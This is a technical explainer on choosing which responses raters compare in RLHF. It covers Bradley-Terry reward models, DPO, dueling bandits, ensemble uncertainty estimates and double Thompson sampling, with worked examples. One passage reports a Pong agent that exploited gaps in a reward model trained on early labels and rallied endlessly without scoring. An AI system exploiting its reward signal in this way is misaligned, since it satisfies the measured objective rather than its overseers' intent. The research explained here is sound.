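# Using reward-model uncertainty to choose which responses to compare: Thompson sampling and optimism in online preference collection

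## The problem of choosing which responses to compare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. A person, or an AI judge in their place, makes each judgement, which is called a comparison label. A reward model learns from many such labels to score any response to any prompt. Training then pushes the policy, the language model that writes the responses, towards responses that score well.

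Collecting labels takes money or time, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, call the volume of human feedback a major bottleneck. Yet in the usual procedure, the policy writes two responses and a rater compares them, with little attention to whether that pair is worth labeling. If the reward model tracks its own uncertainty, an algorithm can make better use of labels by using that uncertainty to choose which two responses a rater sees. Some researchers do this by Thompson sampling, which acts on randomly drawn guesses about the reward, and some by searching for the most informative pair. Others add an optimism bonus during training, so that the policy itself produces responses that the existing labels reveal little about.

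### The collection loop

All of these methods are changes to one loop.

1. A prompt arrives, from a stored collection or from a user.
2. The policy writes several responses to it, the candidate set.
3. An algorithm picks two of the candidates and sends them to a rater.
4. The rater returns one comparison label.
5. The reward model trains on the new label together with earlier ones.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher, and the next prompt arrives.

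In practice the loop runs in batches. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) sent out 32 prompts at a time and drew 100 candidate responses for each. They skipped step 6, so their language model stayed fixed. To measure performance, they used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses. Their baseline, passive sampling, skips the choice in step 3. It draws two responses from the policy and redraws the second only if it is identical to the first. Earlier ratings affect which pair the next rater sees only through any changes training has made to the policy.

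*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three schedules for collecting labels and updating the models. In offline collection, the starting policy writes every response, raters label all the pairs, and the reward model trains on the whole set before the policy is updated. Periodic collection repeats this process over several rounds. The newest policy writes the responses for each round, and the developers then retrain the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels gathered so far. Online collection makes a small adjustment to both models after every batch and never starts over. In the paper's experiments, each batch had 64 prompts with one label each, and a period lasted 400 batches, or 25,600 labels.

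The schedule matters because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. If all the labels are for the starting policy's responses, the scores become less reliable as training moves the policy further from its starting point. Shorter periods reduce the problem, but each one requires training two models from scratch, which soon takes too much computation to be practical.

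A fully online system can still sample responses passively, as did much of the online work that Liu and colleagues reviewed. They therefore treat online interaction and active choice of responses as separate properties. The distinction matters for claims that a method saves labels. When an experiment compares an online, uncertainty-guided method with an offline one, some of the gain may come from collecting labels online rather than from how the responses were chosen.

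### From labels to scores, and from scores to a policy

Turning labels into scores requires an assumption about how raters choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given prompt x, depend on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

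The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. To fit the reward model, training searches for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the loss

L(r) = − average over labels of log σ(r(x, y_win) − r(x, y_lose)).

Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If two reward functions differ only by a quantity that depends on the prompt alone, they predict the same labels, and no amount of preference data can distinguish them, even if they give the same response very different raw scores. A useful measure of uncertainty therefore has to capture how plausible reward functions differ in their rankings of responses to the same prompt, or in the predicted probability that one response beats the other.

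Policy training then seeks high scores but charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model from which tuning began:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the policy's responses.

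This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned into a training method. Define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt turns it into −β KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its highest value, zero, when π equals π_r. So π_r is the optimum.

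Suppose the reference model generates response A a thousand times less often than response B. The two become equally likely under π_r once A's score exceeds B's by β log 1000, or about 6.9β. With β = 0.1, the required gap is 0.69, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that raters prefer A two times in three. Training can therefore make a very rare response common even when raters prefer it only modestly, provided the reward model has learned that preference from labels.

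Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the DPO identity:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible text. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. Rafailov and colleagues could thus put β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward in the loss and train the policy on comparison labels directly, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning:

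L_DPO(π) = − average over labels of log σ(β log(π(y_win | x)/π_ref(y_win | x)) − β log(π(y_lose | x)/π_ref(y_lose | x))).

Read this way, every policy has an implicit reward function, so some optimism bonuses can be written as an extra term in the policy's loss.

### Dueling bandits and regret

The standard mathematical model for choosing pairs is the contextual dueling bandit. In a basic bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy result for that option only. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes the central difficulty as balancing exploration, which means trying uncertain options, with exploitation, which means choosing options already known to be good. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. A contextual dueling bandit adds a context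 that changes from round to round. For a language model, the context is the prompt, the options are all the texts the model could write, and the rater picks the winner. There are far too many texts to try each one, so a label on one response is useful mainly because the reward model can use it to infer something about others.

Regret measures how much quality the learner gives up while it learns. Liu and colleagues define the regret of one round as

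R = P(y_best beats y₁) + P(y_best beats y₂) − 1,

where y_best is the best response to that prompt. Each probability is one half when the response shown is as good as the best, so R is zero only if both are. Under the Bradley-Terry model one can measure the shortfall in true reward instead:

R = r(x, y_best) − ½ (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂)).

If the best response has a true reward of 2 and the rater sees responses worth 1 and 0, the regret of that round is 1.5. The two definitions are on different scales, but one is zero exactly when the other is. Cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds. The first definition also works without Bradley-Terry scores. When raters' preferences form cycles, no single score can describe them, so theorists look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

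Whether to minimise cumulative regret depends on who reads the responses. When a company collects comparisons from users of a deployed assistant, every round's regret counts because those users are its customers. Liu and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which sometimes asks a user to choose between two answers, both of which have to be good. Paid annotators, by contrast, receive the same wage for comparing two poor responses as for comparing two excellent ones, and the developer cares only about the final policy. Bandit theorists call this best arm identification. It permits much bolder choices, because a strange response that will probably lose is worth showing if the label would resolve an uncertainty. But Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that a method that selects responses only for the information they provide may go on refining its estimate of a response that earlier labels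 have already shown to be poor.

### How passive sampling wastes labels

One prompt from Asghari and colleagues asks the model to say, without giving reasons, whether a comment is negative or positive in sentiment. The comment states that about 20% of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers. The responses from their model included "Positive.", "Positive sentiment." and "Neutral." Suppose, with invented frequencies, that the policy answers "Positive." 60% of the time, "Positive sentiment." 30%, "Negative." 9% and "Neutral." 1%. Suppose also that earlier labels on similar prompts make it certain that raters will reject "Negative.", but nobody yet knows how they would judge "Neutral." for a plain statement of fact.

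| Pair that passive sampling sends | Share of labels | What the label teaches |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." | 71% | Almost nothing: the answers mean the same |
| Either of these and "Negative." | 26% | Almost nothing: the outcome is already known |
| Any pair with "Neutral." | 3% | Usually whether raters prefer it |

In the top row, the responses have the same content, so every plausible reward function gives each about a 50% chance of winning. The outcome is hard to predict, but observing it does not help to decide which reward function is right, because they all make about the same prediction. Comparisons should therefore be chosen by epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and which more labels can remove, rather than by uncertainty about the label.

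For the pairs with "Negative.", the plausible reward functions again agree, giving "Negative." perhaps a 97% chance of losing. Labels on pairs where the functions agree can't distinguish between them, however many are collected. But the functions disagree about the pair "Positive." and "Neutral." Suppose one plausible reward function gives "Neutral." a 90% chance of winning, another gives it 10%, and the two are equally credible. If "Neutral." wins, that single label makes the first function nine times as credible as the second.

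The example exaggerates the waste. Real passive sampling wastes less than 97% of its labels, because long responses are seldom so nearly identical and a label on one prompt can improve the reward model's predictions on others. The example also considers only one point in training, but which outcomes the reward model can already predict changes as labels come in. Early on, when it can predict few of them, most pairs of reasonably different responses are worth comparing. How much careful selection can help should therefore depend on how many labels have already been collected.

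Selecting from a candidate set deals with the first two kinds of waste but only partly with the rare good response. An algorithm cannot send "Neutral." to a rater unless the policy writes it. If the policy writes it 1% of the time, a set of 16 candidates (the number Asghari and colleagues use) contains it about 15% of the time, and a set of 100 about 63%. If the policy writes it one time in a million, sets of either size would almost never contain it. The policy then has to change first, either because training on other labels happens to make such responses more common or because an optimism bonus pushes it towards them.

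### Where the idea came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the loop and was the first attempt at this scale to guide it by a reward model's uncertainty. The learners were simulated robots and Atari game players. Raters watched two video clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Policy training, clip selection and reward-model training ran at the same time and passed results to one another.

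To choose clips, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the labels. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as raters would see, used each predictor to predict which clip a rater would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation. They thought a better rule would estimate the expected value of the information in each query, but left that harder calculation for later.

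They then removed parts of the system one at a time, using simulated labels that followed each task's true reward. Each robotics task had 700 labels and five runs, and most of the Atari games had 5,500 labels and three runs. One variant picked its queries at random, and in some tasks this worked better than using the ensemble to choose them. Clarke's Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), describes the results as mixed, with gains on some tasks and either no significant difference or a loss on others.

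A different ablation in the same work had a much clearer result. When all the queries came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In the table-tennis game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The first evidence therefore favoured collecting labels throughout training far more strongly than choosing them by uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues also doubted that reducing the number of labels further would save much money. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for an Atari run. That estimate is for clips that a rater could judge in a few seconds and does not apply to long written answers.

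The follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), stopped using the ensemble's uncertainty to choose clips and chose them at random. It reports that the uncertainty estimates did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed down updates to the reward model.

One cause Clarke suspected was large batches, whose pairs may each be informative but repeat one another. Another was the small pool of candidates, since ten times as many pairs may still contain no informative behaviour if such behaviour is rare. On CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, he first tried four different measures of uncertainty and found no significant difference between them. He concluded that the benefit of choosing by uncertainty depends on how often the learner produces informative behaviour and on how many labels a good reward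 model needs; random choice is hard to beat when a few labels are enough.

The first results on language were no better. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) fine-tuned an ensemble of language models on preference comparisons and found no benefit from active selection over random sampling. On a synthetic dataset, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate where its members agreed than where they disagreed. This suggests that the problem lay in the uncertainty estimates rather than the selection rule, because no rule that chooses pairs by disagreement can help much if disagreement barely predicts error.

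Dwaracherla and colleagues reported substantial savings in 2024 with a different design, in which many small networks, the ensemble heads, share one language model as their backbone. They believed theirs were the first such results for large language models. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) surveys recent methods that use ensemble disagreement to select comparisons for annotation, as well as others that penalise the policy for responses whose reward is uncertain. A response with an uncertain reward is a bad training target but may be worth asking a rater about. Both uses depend on uncertainty estimates that are high where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

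## How a reward model represents its own uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single number, which is enough to train a policy but doesn't show whether thousands of similar labels support it or none. An ensemble of heads provides the two other things an algorithm needs to choose pairs by uncertainty: a way to draw a plausible reward function, meaning one that fits the labels collected so far, and a measure of how much the plausible functions disagree about the difference in reward between two responses.

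### Five responses under five heads

Suppose a reward model has five ensemble heads and the policy has written five responses to one prompt. The scores below are invented. Each head's column shows the scores from one plausible reward function.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
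| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| D | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −2 | −2.0 | 2.00 |
| E | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −1.8 | 2.05 |

The spread is the standard deviation across heads. With K heads, where head k gives the reward rₖ and the mean is r̄, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, defines it as

u = √( Σₖ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1) ).

An algorithm that used only the mean scores would choose A and B for the rater to compare. Every head scores A 0.5 above B, which implies a 62% chance that A wins, so the label would not help distinguish between the heads. The algorithm would leave out C, even though C's mean is only 0.1 below B's and heads 2 and 4 score C highest.

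### Why the spread of a difference needs both responses

C, D and E have similar spreads, but those spreads don't show which comparisons are uncertain. For that, one has to know whether two rewards rise and fall together from head to head:

Var(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) = Var(r(y₁)) + Var(r(y₂)) − 2 Cov(r(y₁), r(y₂)).

Cov is the covariance. It is positive when the heads that score one response highly also score the other highly, and negative when they score the other low.

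| Pair | Gap under heads 1 to 5 | Spread if the rewards varied independently | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| C minus D | 4, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 2.51 | 0.55 |
| D minus E | −4, 4, −4, 4, −1 | 2.86 | 4.02 |

The heads assign different scores to C and to D, but every head predicts at least a 95% chance that C beats D. The predicted chance that D beats E ranges from 2% to 98% across heads. A rule that added up the uncertainties in the two responses' scores would treat both pairs as almost equally uncertain.

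Some published methods do add them up. *RewardUQ* and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a system for collecting preference data, both put an interval of r̄ ± βu around each response's reward. (This β is a scaling factor, unrelated to the penalty on drift from the reference model.) They calculate the lowest plausible chance that one response wins from the bottom of its interval and the top of its rival's. With β = 1, C's chance of beating D runs from 47% to 99.9%, although it is at least 95% under every head. Thompson sampling in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also draws each response's score independently from within its interval, so it can occasionally rank D above C, even though all five heads rank C higher. Taking every score from the same head avoids this.

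Spreads computed separately for each response also include variation in the prompt-only constants that cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that a large variance across an ensemble may mean only that its members have learned different but equivalent solutions. If head 1 added 10 to all five of its scores, its predictions would not change, but the spread for A would rise from 0 to 4.47.

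Melikidze and colleagues address this by adding to the training loss a small penalty on the square of the two responses' summed rewards, which keeps every head's scores centred near zero. Xu and colleagues train a model that takes both responses together and outputs the difference in reward directly. Asghari and colleagues compute the variance of the predicted preference probability for the pair, where any constant cancels out. Drawing a whole reward function also avoids the problem, since adding a constant to one head's scores doesn't change how that head ranks the responses.

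### Building the ensemble

The construction that most of these systems share goes as follows.

1. A pretrained language model, the backbone, processes the prompt and the response and produces an embedding, a long list of numbers from its last layer.
2. Each head, a small neural network, converts that embedding into one reward. The heads share the embedding, so adding more of them costs little compared with running the language model again.
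3. The developers give every head different random initial weights. Before any labels arrive, the heads are therefore a sample of random reward functions.
4. Every head trains on comparison labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. The heads come to agree about responses like those in the labels, and ideally go on disagreeing about unfamiliar ones.
5. To draw a plausible reward function, the algorithm picks an index z at random and scores all the candidates with head z.

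Researchers call a network that takes such an index as an extra input an epistemic neural network.

Step 4 can fail. Standard regularisation, which discourages large weights, pulls every head towards zero and so towards the same function. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead pull each head towards its own initial weights. Leaving out the centring penalty, the loss that Melikidze and colleagues use for this purpose is

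L = (1/K) Σₖ [ L_BT(θₖ) + λ ‖θₖ − θₖ⁰‖² ],

where θₖ holds the current weights of head k, θₖ⁰ holds its initial weights, and L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss. If the labels have no bearing on some part of a head, that part stays close to its random start, and no two heads started in the same place. The pull should weaken as evidence accumulates, so Dwaracherla and colleagues made λ inversely proportional to the number of labels collected. Melikidze and colleagues let it decay exponentially.

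Asghari and colleagues keep the heads' predictions different in another way. Each ensemble member adds the outputs of two networks: a prior network, whose random weights stay fixed, and a trained network, which learns from labels. Suppose one prior network scores response P above response Q by 2, and another scores it below by 1. If labels show that P should lead by 0.5, the first member's trained network learns a correction of −1.5 and the second's learns +1.5, so the members agree. If the labels included nothing like this pair, neither trained network would learn a correction for it, and the members would still differ by roughly 3.

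### The designs of 2024 and 2026

Both designs come from the same group at Google DeepMind, but the later one is much larger.

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) | Asghari and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Gemini Nano, frozen throughout | Gemma with 9 billion parameters, updated during training |
| Ensemble | 10 heads | 100 prior networks and 100 trained networks |
| Hidden layers in each network | Two of 128 units | Two of 256 units (prior), two of 1,024 (trained) |
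| What keeps members different | Pull towards initial weights | Fixed prior networks |
| Separate point estimate | None in the ensemble model | One head with two layers of 1,024 units |

The 2026 design gets its point estimate from an ordinary reward head that outputs a single value. After each batch of labels, training updates both this head and the backbone. Each of the 100 trained networks in the ensemble then learns from the same labels while the backbone stays frozen, so the ensemble can guide the choice of responses without its training altering the main reward model. According to Asghari and colleagues, all the extra networks together add well under 5% to the parameter count.

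Updating the backbone addresses a limitation that Dwaracherla and colleagues acknowledged in their design. They expected better performance from tuning the language model as well as the heads, but left open how to explore while doing so. Updating the backbone also changes the embeddings that the prior networks receive, so their outputs can shift during training even though their weights stay fixed.

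### Testing predictions of labels together

A reward model's accuracy on single labels shows almost nothing about its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model has two equally credible heads, and one gives P a 90% chance of beating Q while the other gives it 10%. Their average is 50%. A point estimate that scores P and Q equally also predicts 50%, so it does as well as the two-headed model on any one label.

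The point estimate and the ensemble differ when they have to predict two labels on the same pair. Under the point estimate, the labels are independent coin tosses, so the chance that P wins both is 25%. Under the ensemble, it is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 41%, and the chance that P loses both is also 41%. If one of the heads is right, the two labels agree 82% of the time. Predictions are usually penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and here the average penalty is 1.16 for the ensemble and 1.39 for the point estimate.

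The joint prediction also shows how much the result of one comparison changes the prediction for the next, which is the quantity that matters for selection. Once P has won the first comparison, the ensemble's probability that P wins the next rises from 50% to 82%, whereas the point estimate's probability stays at 50% until the model is retrained.

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran a test of this kind after training a point-estimate reward model and an ensemble on 40,000 labels from a simulated rater. The two had similar penalties on single labels, but the ensemble did much better on joint predictions. The researchers call this result a sanity check, which is about right, because a point estimate cannot represent dependence between labels and is therefore a weak baseline. They had also used the joint score to choose the learning rate for both models.

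### The shared-backbone problem

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used separate copies of one pretrained model for the ensemble that failed to beat random selection in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They gave each copy a new random final layer and fine-tuned all its layers on its own random resample of the labels, so the members shared no backbone. Their main model had 417 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the task was to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred.

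At each step, the algorithm was given 16 existing comparisons and chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096. Over five runs, the failure occurred with all three rules Gleave and Irving tried: a form of Thompson sampling, selection by the ensemble's variance, and uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%.

Gleave and Irving then checked the uncertainty estimates. They used a reward model trained on the full dataset in place of the raters, so they knew the true probability of every label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all began from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each member close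 to that starting point, which also limits how much the members can differ.

By this reasoning, heads on a single frozen backbone should do even worse. If the backbone gives two responses nearly the same embedding, every head gives them nearly the same reward. The ensemble then gives each response about a 50% chance of being preferred, with almost no spread across heads, even if raters would strongly prefer one. Adding more heads or prior networks doesn't help, because they all receive the same embeddings. Updating the backbone can separate the two embeddings, but the update has to come from labels on other pairs, because a rule that selects pairs with large spread will not select this one.

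Yet the 2024 experiment reduced the number of labels needed using small heads on a frozen backbone. It differed from Gleave and Irving's experiment in too many ways to isolate the reason for the different results. Dwaracherla and colleagues deliberately kept their heads different from one another, and their algorithm chose from 100 fresh responses to each prompt rather than from 16 existing pairs. Gleave and Irving had warned that choosing from an existing pool might understate the benefit of selection, and that random choice might be unusually strong on a task as narrow as summarisation.

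### Do better estimates lead to better labels?

Newer work gives stronger evidence that uncertainty estimates can locate a reward model's errors. Xu and colleagues measured uncertainty by how far each pair lay from the training data, and found that accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on two standard benchmarks. They then sent the most uncertain pairs to a slower, more accurate AI judge. This improved both preference accuracy and the resulting policy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. However, the judge's verdict only replaced the reward model's prediction for that pair. The experiment did not test whether training on labels for uncertain pairs would improve predictions on other pairs, which labels collected for training need to do.

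The choice of uncertainty method may matter less than the backbone. *RewardUQ* compared the accuracy and calibration of ensembles and Bayesian alternatives, and found that model size and starting point had the largest effects. It concludes that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling, as Melikidze and colleagues do. That advice fits the shared-backbone problem, since such a backbone is more likely to separate responses that raters would judge differently. But *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only when the two responses' separate intervals do not overlap. At β = 1 it would class C against D as unconfident, so its rankings may not carry over to rules that use the spread of the reward difference.

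*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found ensembles and several other methods generally useful for identifying reliable reward predictions, but their performance varied across datasets.

The most direct evidence on label selection comes from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which used Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Its algorithms chose labels in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and caught up later. A rule that combined it with D-optimal design, which spreads labels over the kinds of response where the model's estimates are least certain, predicted preferences more accurately than either method alone. The early gain would be expected if a predicted preference close to 50% is a poor guide to which labels to collect while data are scarce. These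 results measure the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of a policy trained with it.

Melikidze and colleagues trained policies on the labels they collected, but they compared selection rules using one type of ensemble and left other uncertainty estimators to future work. Researchers have therefore largely yet to measure how many labels a better uncertainty estimate would save under the same selection rule.

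## Thompson sampling with two draws

An ensemble supplies many plausible reward functions. Thompson sampling draws one at random and chooses the response that function scores highest. The method was originally used to choose one option per round, but a rater compares two responses at a time, so a second draw chooses the other one.

### One option per round

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for clinical trials of two treatments. The learner keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards given the results so far. In each round it draws one set of rewards from the posterior, chooses the option with the highest drawn reward, observes the result and updates the posterior.

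*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. Options 1 and 2 have had 600 and 400 successes in 1,000 trials each, and option 3 has had two successes in five trials. A greedy algorithm picks option 1 and will probably keep picking it forever, because no single result can change an estimate based on 1,000 trials by much. An algorithm that sometimes experiments at random will try options 2 and 3 equally often, although option 2 is almost certainly worse than option 1. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the results so far, which is about 0.82 for option 1, 0 for option 2 and 0.18 for option 3.

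The learner draws a plausible success rate for each option, and the rate drawn for option 2 is almost never higher than the rate drawn for option 1. If the learner instead simulated a single trial of each option, option 2 would succeed while option 1 failed about 16% of the time, however much data it had.

With an ensemble, drawing a reward function means picking a head. In the earlier table of five invented responses, heads 1, 3 and 5 rank A first, and heads 2 and 4 rank C first. Thompson sampling with one option per round would therefore choose A 60% of the time and C 40%.

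### Why a comparison needs a second draw

If the algorithm draws one reward function and picks the pair with the highest total reward, it picks the best response twice, and the label is random. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) describes the resulting dilemma. An algorithm that minimises regret must eventually compare the winner with itself, because any other pair includes a worse option. But if it starts comparing an inferior option with itself, it learns nothing and can keep repeating that comparison.

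Sending the top two responses under a single draw does not work well either. Heads 1, 3 and 5 all rank A first and B second, so 60% of the labels would be for A against B, a pair on which all the heads make the same prediction.

If the algorithm independently draws a second reward function and takes its best response, the two selected responses differ only when two plausible reward functions disagree about which response is best. The resulting label gives direct evidence about that disagreement.

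### Wu and Liu's algorithm

Wu and Liu worked with a fixed set of M options. They gave each pair its own win probability instead of assuming that each option has a score, so preferences can form cycles. They defined the winner as the option that beats the most others. For each pair, the algorithm keeps a beta posterior over the win probability, based on how many times each option has beaten the other. Each round has five steps.

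1. For every pair, compute a confidence interval for the win probability.
2. Count how many rivals each option would beat if its win probabilities were at the top of their intervals. Keep only the options with the highest count.
3. Draw a win probability for every pair from the posteriors. The first choice is the remaining option that beats the most others in this draw.
4. Make a fresh draw of each option's chance of beating the first choice, setting the first choice's chance against itself at one half. Discard any option whose whole interval lies above one half, since it almost certainly beats the first choice already. The second choice is the option with the highest drawn chance among the rest.
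5. Collect the label and update the counts.

If every rival's drawn chance of beating the first choice in step 4 is below one half, the algorithm compares the first choice with itself. It does this more and more often once it has found the winner.

The eliminations in steps 2 and 4 prevent the algorithm from getting stuck. Suppose there are five options, option 1 beats each of the others 50.1% of the time, and option 2 always beats options 3, 4 and 5. Because option 1's win probabilities are so close to one half, it wins only about two of its four contests in a typical draw, while option 2 wins at least three. Without elimination, step 3 would go on choosing option 2 for a long time. With elimination, repeated comparisons against option 1 eventually bring the top of option 2's interval below one half, and step 2 removes option 2.

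Wu and Liu proved that, if no two options are exactly tied, expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than M² log T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. With one further assumption about ties, the bound improves to M log T + M² log log T when a single option beats all the others. They also ran simulations with preferences derived from Microsoft search-ranking data, taking five ranking methods at a time and averaging over 500 runs. When one method beat all the others, their algorithm had lower regret than every earlier algorithm they tried. When several methods tied for the most wins, one other algorithm did better. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) explains that Wu and Liu's algorithm breaks ties at random and so explores every potential winner, which means its regret grows with the number of potential winners. A variant that broke ties by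 estimated regret did better than the other algorithm on this dataset.

The elimination in step 2 rarely took effect in most of the practical settings Wu and Liu simulated. Three of the paper's six conference reviewers asked what would happen without the eliminations (NIPS, 2016). The version for language models leaves them out.

It also resembles a simpler algorithm, Self-Sparring, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*. Self-Sparring draws a success rate for every option and picks the option with the highest draw, then repeats the process independently to pick the second. They proved that it converges to the best option if the options have a consistent ranking and the chance of winning rises steadily enough with the gap in quality. That proof treats the options as independent. A second version models the similarity between options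 statistically, so a label on one option also changes the estimates for similar ones. Comparing language model responses requires something like this, because almost every response is new.

| | Wu and Liu | Sui and colleagues | Dwaracherla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm draws | A win probability for every pair | A success rate for every option | One head, which scores every candidate |
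| Second choice | The strongest challenger to the first choice | The best option in a new draw | The best candidate under a new head |
| If both choices are the same | Compares the option with itself | Compares the option with itself | Draws again |
| Elimination of likely losers | Yes | No | No |

### The version for language models

For each prompt, the double Thompson sampling algorithm that Dwaracherla and colleagues used works as follows.

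1. Sample N candidate responses from the policy.
2. Draw a head at random and take the candidate it scores highest. This is the first response.
3. Draw a head again, independently, and take its highest-scoring candidate.
4. If this is the same as the first response, repeat step 3, up to K times.
5. If all K tries return the first response, choose the second response uniformly at random from the candidates.
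6. Send the pair to the rater.

In the five-response example, the first response is A with probability 60% and C with probability 40%. The algorithm then redraws until a head picks the other of the two. With K = 30, the chance of reaching the random choice in step 5 is about one in eight million, so the pair is effectively always A and C.

The heads give A between a 27% and an 88% chance of beating C. If the algorithm reweighted the heads by Bayes' rule, their combined probability that C is the best response would rise from 40% to 74% if C won and fall to 18% if A won. In practice, the algorithm instead trains every head on the new label, which should move the probability in the same direction. The heads disagree even more about D and E, but every head scores A above both. A label comparing D and E could not change which response looks best for this prompt, and the algorithm does not select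 that pair.

Redrawing shows the rater unlikely winners more often than their probabilities suggest. Suppose that, under a large ensemble, three responses have a 90%, 9% and 1% chance of being best. Two independent draws would pick the same response 82% of the time. With redrawing, the second response appears in about 90% of the comparisons and the third in about 10%.

The size of the ensemble limits this effect. Ten heads can rank at most ten different responses first, so at least 90 out of 100 candidates can reach the rater only through the random choice in step 5. If nine heads rank one response first, the tenth ranks another first, and the first draw picks one of the nine, then 30 redraws miss the tenth head only about 4% of the time. But when all ten heads rank the same response first, the second response is always random. The rater then compares the top-ranked response with an ordinary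 sample from the policy, and the outcome may be easy to predict.

The rule also depends only on which response each head ranks first, not on how much the heads disagree about the pair. Suppose two candidates have almost the same wording, and one head scores the first 0.01 higher while another scores the second 0.01 higher. Double Thompson sampling may select this pair, although both heads predict a nearly 50–50 result. With 100 samples from one policy, such near-duplicates are likely on prompts with short answers.

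*AERO* (2026), a method for online preference learning with a limited number of labels, builds on the same kind of ensemble. Each member votes for the candidate it scores highest among the N. In the five-response example, A would get three votes and C would get two.

### Four rules on the same prompts

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with passive sampling and two other ways of choosing from the candidates. Boltzmann sampling uses an ordinary reward model with no measure of uncertainty. It picks candidate n with probability

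qₙ = exp(r(x, yₙ)/τ) / Σₘ exp(r(x, yₘ)/τ),

and then picks a second, different candidate in the same way. The temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. A very high temperature reproduces passive sampling, and a temperature close to zero selects the two highest-scoring responses. The fourth rule, infomax, picks the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the heads.

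The next table applies the four rules to the five responses, assuming that the policy generates each response equally often and that the ordinary reward model has learned the heads' mean scores.

| Rule | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|
| Passive sampling | Any of the ten pairs, with equal probability |
| Boltzmann sampling, τ = 0.1 | A and B 73% of the time, A and C 27% |
| Infomax | D and E |
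| Double Thompson sampling | A and C |

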